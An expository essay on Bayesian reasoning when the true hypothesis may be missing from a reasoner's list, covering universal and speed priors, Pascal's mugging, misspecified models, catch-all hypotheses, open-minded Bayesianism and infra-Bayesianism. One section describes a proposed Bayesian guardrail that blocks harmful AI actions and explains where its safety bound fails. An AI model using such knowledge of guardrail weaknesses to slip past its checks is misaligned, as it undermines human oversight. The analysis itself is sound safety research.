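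Suppose Anna and Ben each keep only programs of up to 1,000 bits and stop any that run too long. A certain loop world takes 900 bits in Ben's language and 1,100 in Anna's. If they live in that world, Ben can learn that they do. Anna's length limit gives it a prior of zero, so no amount of shared evidence will bring her to Ben's view unless one of her other programs happens to predict the same observations. Under the full universal prior, the 200-bit difference would only have delayed her. The dilemma is serious for anyone building a reasoner, but an ideal reasoner can still rely on the first reply.

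Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, may not settle how much probability strange worlds should get. Sterkenburg doubts that the universal prior supports it. Mathematicians can define the same family of priors with random inputs other than fair coin tosses, and then a program's length no longer fixes its weight. The proof that the prior learns every computable pattern uses only dominance, and any prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis on the right list has dominance. Every predictor favours what is simple in some language, so advice to favour simplicity means little until someone specifies the language.

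He is right that the proofs don't show simple worlds to be more probable, though a weak form of Occam's razor follows from arithmetic. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions of exactly 1,000 bits. If they describe different worlds, the probabilities of those worlds add up to at most 1, so a typical one can't have a probability much higher than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Most worlds with long descriptions therefore have tiny priors in any language. But we can't conclude from this that a particular loop world with a 500-bit description should have a lower prior than a causal world with a 450-bit one.

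### The cost of computing time

The universal prior ignores how long a program takes to run. In 2002, Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior as an alternative. It is based on a method that runs all programs in phases and gives shorter programs more time, so that in phase i, a program of L bits may run for 2^(i − L) steps. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, a program that takes t steps to print the data gets a weight of 2^(−2L)/t. They also study a variant with a weight of 2^(−L)/t, in which doubling the running time or adding one bit to the program halves the weight.

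For the 48-bit loop world, the penalty depends on how the program searches. If each check takes one step, the variant gives these costs:

| Method | Histories to check | Factor | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every candidate history | 2⁴⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 48 |
| Try each starting grid with both states of the looped cell | 2¹⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 17 |
| Start from a given grid and try both states | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

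The last program has to contain the starting grid, which adds 16 bits to its length, but a causal Life world needs a starting grid as well. So the loop itself adds a penalty of only about one bit, for computing time. Independent loops still add little to the penalty, because a program can solve them one after another. If a million loops all depend on one another and there is no shortcut for solving them, the penalty could reach a million bits.

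Someone might use a time loop to solve a puzzle whose 100-bit answer can only be found by trying every possibility. A program for this world can spend up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps searching, or contain the answer and be 100 bits longer. The variant penalizes both equally. But the steps for successive puzzles add up, so solving ten by search takes up to 10 × 2¹⁰⁰ steps, a penalty of about 103 bits, while storing ten answers carries a penalty of 1,000. After a few puzzles, a reasoner with this prior would strongly prefer the hypothesis that something in its world really finds the answers.

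Halting oracles get much less probability under the speed prior. The universal prior can account for a million answers in order with a program of about 530 bits, but that program must run until the slowest of the halting programs stops. If this takes more than 2^1,000,000 steps, a reasoner with the speed prior does better to treat the answers as coin tosses.

Filan and colleagues prove that, under their variant, all the records of observations that no program can print within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t. In return, a program can approximate either speed prior as closely as we like, which is impossible for the universal prior. The approximation takes exponential time for Schmidhuber's prior and doubly exponential time for the variant. A reasoner using either prior learns to predict any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time, with errors that grow only with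 the logarithm of the sequence's length. With the variant, the reasoner also learns to predict worlds that involve chance if a program can estimate their probabilities in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether this is true of Schmidhuber's prior.

A prior that penalizes computation time makes sense for a reasoner with limited resources, which can't use predictions that arrive too late. It is harder to see why worlds that are slow to compute should be less likely to exist. A commenter on *Causal Universes* suggested that anyone simulating worlds with limited resources would prefer causal ones, but this assumes that someone is simulating us. Quantum mechanics is a reason to be cautious about such a prior, because the known general methods for simulating it on an ordinary computer take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. A physicist with a speed prior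 would have expected quantum mechanics to fail for large systems, only because they are hard to simulate.

### Large worlds

The instructions for finding an observer in a world count toward a program's length. Finney, building on a proposal by Dai, noted that this makes large worlds less probable. Picking out one of N places takes about log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of places adds one bit, and making a world 10³⁰ times as large adds about 100. He predicted that the universe should not be much bigger than humans need to exist, or contain vastly more aliens than people.

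The penalty is smaller if a large world contains more copies of the same experience. The universal prior adds up all the programs that print an observer's data, including those that print it from different places in the same world. The penalty therefore depends on the share of places that match the data rather than the size of the world. An infinite universe such as Gödel's need not have a low prior if the same experiences recur throughout it at a steady rate.

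After n quantum events with two equally likely results, it takes n bits to find an observer's branch in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Specifying what happened in a world with a single history and true chance also takes n bits, so size gives no reason to prefer such a world to many worlds. Finney thought size was a serious problem for many worlds, but also saw that a single random history needs just as many bits. Finney concluded that if only one history is real, its apparent randomness probably comes from a short program, though nobody has found one.

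### Worlds that give one person vast influence

Suppose a stranger asks a woman for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save N lives. The stranger can write an enormous N, such as the 3^^^3 in Dai's argument, with only a few symbols. Under a prior based on description length, a vastly larger N therefore makes the promise only slightly less probable. If the woman multiplies this probability by N to decide, she will pay whenever N is large enough.

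One remedy is to divide by N the prior of any hypothesis in which the reasoner decides the fate of N other people. Only one of these N + 1 people is in the deciding position, so the reasoner is unlikely to be that person when N is large. A program needs about log₂ N bits to pick that person out, which lowers its prior by about a factor of N. The expected number of lives saved then stays below about one, however large N is.

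In "Pascal's Muggle" (2013), Yudkowsky worries that this penalty can block belief whatever the evidence. When N is 10³⁰, the penalty is about 100 bits, which a hundred correct predictions of coin tosses would offset. But suppose the woman's senses take in ten million bits a second for 80 years, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits. Random noise would produce any particular record of that length with a probability of 2 to the power of minus 2.5 × 10¹⁶, so the record can raise a hypothesis's odds against noise by a factor of at most 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10¹⁶. This is far too little to overcome a penalty of 1/3^^^3, even if the stranger works miracles in front of her every day of her life.

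The penalty depends on how many people a hypothesis would let someone affect, not on how strange it is. It doesn't apply to a box that predicts coin tosses, because the box gives nobody power over 3^^^3 people. But suppose physicists find evidence for a law that allows unlimited computation, which they could use to create and run 3^^^3 simulated people. Under the penalty, they would have to reject ordinary laboratory results because of what they could do if the results were right, which seems unreasonable. It may be better to leave the prior alone and limit how much an enormous N counts in a decision, since the stranger's offer is a problem about what to do rather than which worlds are possible.

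### What our causal universe suggests

The strength of Yudkowsky's hint that only causal worlds can be real depends on how we weight the alternatives. Suppose one hypothesis says that only causal worlds are real, and a second says that all logically consistent worlds are. Let f be the share of observers who would be in causal worlds if the second were true, with each world's observers counted by its weight. The probability of finding ourselves in a causal world is 1 under the first hypothesis and f under the second, so this observation favours the first by 1/f to 1.

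Yudkowsky thought f was small because logical universes vastly outnumber causal ones. But we can't get probabilities by counting worlds, because infinitely many worlds can't all have the same positive probability. A commenter on *Causal Universes* asked whether we should be surprised to live in a causal universe if simpler worlds have more weight and causal worlds are much easier to compute. In that case f could be close to 1, and our experience would be almost no evidence about whether other worlds are real.

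The reply needs one correction, because a world that is hard to compute can still have a short program. Under the universal prior, loop worlds are at a disadvantage only because their programs are longer. If all their programs had to begin with the same 100 bits of search instructions, the loop worlds would have a total weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however many there were. This limit disappears in a language built around constraints. A speed prior may restore part of the disadvantage, at least for loops that require a long search. Both the reply and Yudkowsky's argument therefore work in some languages and not in others.

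Another commenter responded to the selection effect described in the first section, arguing that intelligence would also work in a world like Harry Potter's, which is predictable apart from a few Time-Turners. Selection can therefore explain why we see a mostly causal world, but not why we see no exceptions.

We also don't know that there are no exceptions to causality. One reader gave worlds with rare exceptions four or five times the probability of entirely causal worlds, because so many more of them fit what people have observed. This estimate again relies on counting worlds, even though every exception needs an extra rule that lowers a world's weight. But the reader was right that our observations can't distinguish an entirely causal world from one whose only time loops are inside distant black holes.

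Even after a fairly strong hint that not all consistent worlds are real, new evidence could still persuade the reasoner that time loops exist. If f were 1/1,000 and the two hypotheses started with equal probability, our experience would reduce the probability that all consistent worlds are real to about 0.1%. Ten more correct printouts from the box would offset this ten-bit reduction.

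## Worlds missing from the list

No matter how a reasoner divides its prior probability, some world that can be described will get none. If the reasoner lives in such a world, it will keep using Bayes's rule to compare the hypotheses on its list, even though all of them are false.

### When every listed hypothesis is false

Suppose a reasoner allows for only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 1/3 of the time and one that lands heads 2/3 of the time, and starts at even odds. The actual coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds of the second kind and each tail halves them, so the odds are 2^(heads − tails) to 1. The reasoner is 99.9% sure of the second kind when heads are ten ahead, and just as sure of the first when tails are ten ahead.

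In a series of fair tosses, the typical size of the lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, the reasoner has about a 93% chance of being at least 99.9% sure of one of its two false hypotheses. But with probability 1, the lead returns to zero infinitely often, so the reasoner swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

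*Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox* (Autzen 2018) gets a similar result when each false hypothesis covers a range of biases. If the two ranges stop short of 1/2 by the same distance, after enough tosses of a fair coin the probability of a bias towards heads is close to either 0 or 1, with equal chance. Autzen thinks a good method should end at even odds, since neither hypothesis is nearer the truth. The problem also arises in biology, where researchers who reconstruct the family trees of species from genetic data often get implausibly high probabilities for particular trees. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu 2018) traces this to comparisons between models that are all wrong.

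Usually one false hypothesis is closer to the truth than the others, meaning that it has the lowest average log loss per observation, and the reasoner settles on it. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the probability ends up within a particular set of hypotheses, though it may never settle within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the probability gathers around the closest hypotheses even when no finite set of numbers can describe the hypotheses.

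Suppose the box that predicts coin tosses uses a time loop and is always right, but the reasoner has never listed time loops. It considers only chance, which makes each printout right half the time, and a trick that works 90% of the time. Every correct printout favours the trick by 1.8 to 1, so the reasoner soon becomes nearly certain of the trick. It then loses about 0.15 bits on every printout forever, because it keeps giving failure a 10% chance. The trick gives a run of 67 correct printouts a probability of less than one in a thousand, which should look suspicious. But Bayes's rule only compares the listed explanations with each other, and chance gives the run a far lower probability.

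*Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) shows that some other rules can do better than Bayes's when the truth is unlisted. One such rule moves the reasoner's belief only part of the way to the value Bayes's rule gives. Suppose the reasoner with the two kinds of coin is 80% sure of the second kind. Bayes's rule would raise this to 88.9% after a head and lower it to 66.7% after a tail, which averages 77.8% for a fair coin. If the reasoner takes smaller and smaller steps towards these values, its belief drifts down to 50%, where it gives heads a probability of 1/2. This works because an average of the two false hypotheses predicts a fair coin correctly. The rule wouldn't help the reasoner learn about the loop, because no average of chance and the 90% trick predicts a box that is always right.

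### A hypothesis for everything else

One remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the listed hypotheses is true. A reader who answered Yudkowsky's exercise concluded that this was the only reasonable approach, and set aside some probability for "Stranger Things" that nobody could yet describe. The reader tried two ways of classifying worlds, and each time Stranger Things seemed to get the largest share of the probability.

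The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed a catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind, but he advised against giving it a numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), because we normally choose a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, and the catch-all doesn't specify a theory.

The catch-all's lack of a definite likelihood is a more serious problem. Suppose the reasoner gives chance 90% and the catch-all 10%, and then sees 67 correct printouts. Chance gives this record a probability of 2⁻⁶⁷. If the unlisted worlds make the record likely, the catch-all is now almost certain. If they make it even less likely than chance does, the catch-all becomes less probable than before. "None of the above" doesn't specify how likely the record is, so the reasoner can't calculate the probability of any hypothesis. It can still compare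 the listed hypotheses with one another, because the unknown likelihood cancels out of their ratios.

We can give the catch-all a likelihood by using an all-purpose predictor in its place. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) adds up the evidence for such a predictor over the best listed hypothesis. This total hardly changes after one freak observation but rises each time a deviation recurs. For the box, we could use the physicists' (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule for decaying particles, counting correct printouts instead of decays. This rule gives n correct printouts in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). After 87 of them, the record is over 100 times as probable under the rule as under the 90% trick. If one of the listed hypotheses were true, the chance of the ratio ever reaching 100 would be at most 1%, so the reasoner has good reason to think its list is incomplete.

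By then the rule also gives the next printout a 98.9% chance of being correct, so the reasoner can make good use of the box. But it has learned only that the box is reliable, not why, and it can't work out what else a time loop would imply, such as the odd coin tosses that postselection predicts before a loop begins. The predictor has also become one more hypothesis on the list, and it would never detect some patterns, such as a box being right only on alternate days.

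### Adding hypotheses later

Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded Bayesianism" lets the reasoner extend its list when somebody thinks of a new hypothesis. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for salmonella. She assumes 1% of dishes are infected if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

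| Hypothesis | Probability of five positive tests | Final probability, from equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000001% |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | 99.97% |

Before she thought of the strips, the evidence made a careless kitchen over three million times as probable as a careful one. To add the new hypothesis, she takes its prior out of the catch-all's share, as if she had assigned it at the start, and then applies the evidence she already has. The ratio of careless to careful stays the same, but both probabilities shrink because the new hypothesis now has a share.

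A reasoner who did this with the box could come to believe in a time loop it had never listed. If someone suggested the loop after 67 correct printouts, and the reasoner gave it a prior of 10⁻²⁰, the odds would immediately be 3 : 2 in favor of the loop over chance. But all of the reasoner's probabilities would then depend on the supposition that the truth is among the hypotheses currently listed. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this limit.

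Economists have studied the same step under the name reverse Bayesianism. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) start from axioms about how people's choices should stay consistent as they become aware of new possibilities. Their rule adds possibilities while keeping the ratios among the old ones, whereas Bayes's rule removes possibilities and keeps the ratios among those that remain. If a reasoner gives trickery 60% and chance 40%, and then gives a newly suggested time loop 10%, trickery falls to 54% and chance to 36%, still a ratio of 3:2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the time loop should get.

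The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected in 2021 that a new possibility can rightly change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, your partner says they have to work late, but you see them enter your best friend's house and conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had never thought of this, and it makes an affair less likely compared with an ordinary friendship.

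Anna Mahtani, also in 2021, showed that the rule can lead to a contradiction. Suppose you are staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who lives there too, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give Bob and the landlord 50% each, so you also give 50% to "The singer is a tenant." Then you realize there may be another tenant. If you give this person 20%, Bob and the landlord fall to 40% each, which keeps their ratio. But the probability that the singer is a tenant is now 60%, so the ratio between "a tenant" and "the landlord" has changed from 1:1 to 3:2. You could keep both ratios only by giving the other tenant a probability of zero.

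Both objections are sound, but they matter less for a reasoner whose hypotheses are exact. "They are just friends" is a vague hypothesis, and the thought of a party changes how well it explains the visit. Wenmackers and Romeijn define each hypothesis by the probabilities it gives to the evidence, which don't change when someone thinks of another hypothesis. Mahtani's case shows that the rule has to apply to particular hypotheses, such as Bob and the landlord, and not to every statement about them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also reduce the probability of old possibilities to zero.

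### What happens to convergence

An ordinary Bayesian whose list of hypotheses contains the truth is almost certain to predict as well as the truth in the long run. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that open-minded Bayesians can lose this guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis. This can happen when someone endlessly proposes false hypotheses designed to fit the past data.

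Suppose the coin is fair and "The coin is fair" is on the list. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis that would have predicted every toss so far, and that now predicts heads with a probability of 90%. The reasoner gives it a thousandth of the fair-coin hypothesis's prior. But the fair-coin hypothesis gives those 20 tosses a probability of only about one in a million, so the reasoner now favors the new hypothesis by about 1,000 to 1 and predicts heads with a probability of nearly 90% instead of 50%. Further tosses will count against the new hypothesis, but by then someone may have proposed another. Even if each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the one before, each will dominate the reasoner's predictions for a while if enough tosses pass between proposals.

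Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by treating a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the earlier data exactly as well as the reasoner did, so its probability when it is added to the list is its prior. If these priors also come out of a fixed reserve, the reasoner's predictions for the next observation will almost surely converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list. Whether the same holds for predictions about the whole future is an open question.

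Under this rule, a time loop that someone proposes after 67 correct printouts starts at 10⁻²⁰ and needs another 67 correct printouts to become as probable as chance. The usual limit on the reasoner's extra log loss still applies, but only to losses after the hypothesis is added. Starting late does little harm if the printouts continue, but a lot if the box has just broken.

Another solution is to use a prior based on description length. A hypothesis that stores the results of 67 random tosses needs about 67 extra bits, and the penalty for those bits cancels the advantage of fitting the data perfectly. The time-loop hypothesis needs no such list, because "The printout matches the toss" stays short however many tosses there have been. A reasoner with such a prior can safely use old evidence, as long as the language for measuring descriptions was chosen before the data came in.

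None of these rules explains where new hypotheses come from. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that a hypothesis space can be fixed mathematically while the learner searches it and considers only some hypotheses at a time. So a reasoner with a rich enough language may have time loops in its space without having thought of them. We would still have to explain how it got that language and the ability to search the space.

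A reasoner may also have to decide whether to look for worlds missing from its list. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that chooses actions partly to find out which of its causal models is right. This agent remains certain that its current list contains the truth, no matter how often surprises have forced it to replace its beliefs. The paper then adds an agent that knows its list may be incomplete and values learning something unforeseeable. This second agent seeks out the unknown only when it expects little from the options it understands, so it might never test a strange box if it was already doing well.

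### Safety bounds that need the truth on the list

The missing truth matters in practice for a proposal to make AI systems safer. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's action if it is too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so they look for an upper limit on it that a Bayesian reasoner could calculate. Their more general result works like this:

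1. The true theory's probability seldom falls very far as data come in. With a chance of at least 99%, it never drops below a hundredth of its prior.
2. The guardrail keeps every theory that has at least a certain small fraction of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If that fraction is less than a hundredth of the true theory's prior, there is a 99% chance that the true theory always stays in the set.
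3. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. As long as the true theory is in the set, the real probability of harm can't be higher.

If the true theory's prior is 10⁻²⁰, the fraction has to be below 10⁻²². The guardrail must then take into account extremely improbable theories, some of which will predict harm from almost any action. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulation in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The guardrail rejected nearly every action when the fraction was very small, but when it was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few and the agent often blew up. The simulated agent always had the true theory on its list.

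If the true theory's prior is zero, no fraction is small enough for the bound to hold. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent observations from a fixed source, the probability will still gather on the theories closest to the truth. But this doesn't restore the limit on harm, since a theory can predict everyday observations better than its rivals and still badly underestimate a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues also list as an open problem whether bounds could rest on partial explanations, which might remove the need for a single theory that is right about everything.

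### Hypotheses that leave parts of the world open

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory of learning based on partial hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis is a single probability distribution over possible series of observations, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of these distributions. For example, the set of all distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0 is a hypothesis about those bits that leaves the others completely open.

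"This box answers correctly" can be a hypothesis of this kind. For the box that predicts coin tosses, the set contains every distribution in which the printout always matches the next morning's toss. These distributions differ in how likely they make heads and in everything else about the world. The set includes a world with a stable time loop and a world where a trickster controls the coin.

A set gives most events a range of probabilities, so the reasoner can't simply calculate an expected payoff. Kosoy and Appel have it judge each action by the lowest expected payoff across the set's distributions. Suppose a ticket costs one dollar and pays three if the printout turns out to be right. Every distribution in the set gives a profit of two dollars, so the reasoner buys it. Now suppose the ticket pays three dollars for heads instead, and the reasoner has to decide before it sees the printout.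 The worst case is a coin that always lands tails, so the reasoner refuses, though most people would accept.

The reasoner can also divide a prior among several such sets and learn which to rely on. With ordinary updating, the worst case can change as evidence comes in and lead the reasoner to abandon a plan that was best at the outset. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the reasoner track how probable each distribution made the evidence, and the payoff the reasoner could have expected if events had gone differently.

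This approach also works for a halting oracle, even though no program can compute all its answers. The set of all histories in which no program's behavior ever contradicts the oracle has a short description, and a program can detect a contradiction when it happens, at least if the oracle gives the number of steps each halting program will take. A reader who answered Yudkowsky's exercise similarly suggested that the AI represent "This is an oracle" by a program that scores only the outcomes it can check, such as whether a given program halts after exactly the number of steps the oracle gave.

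An infra-Bayesian reasoner could therefore benefit from a time loop or an oracle it had never listed, as long as it had listed some regularity that the loop or oracle produces. It wouldn't come to believe in the loop, because the set of worlds with that regularity includes some without a loop. The guarantee is also weaker than the ordinary Bayesian one. If the true world belongs to one of the listed sets, and the reasoner can safely learn to tell the sets apart, it will eventually do about as well as the worst case in that set allows. Its predictions need not converge to the true probabilities for anything the set leaves open. A set that contained every distribution would always include the true world, but its worst case would be so bad that the guarantee would be worthless.
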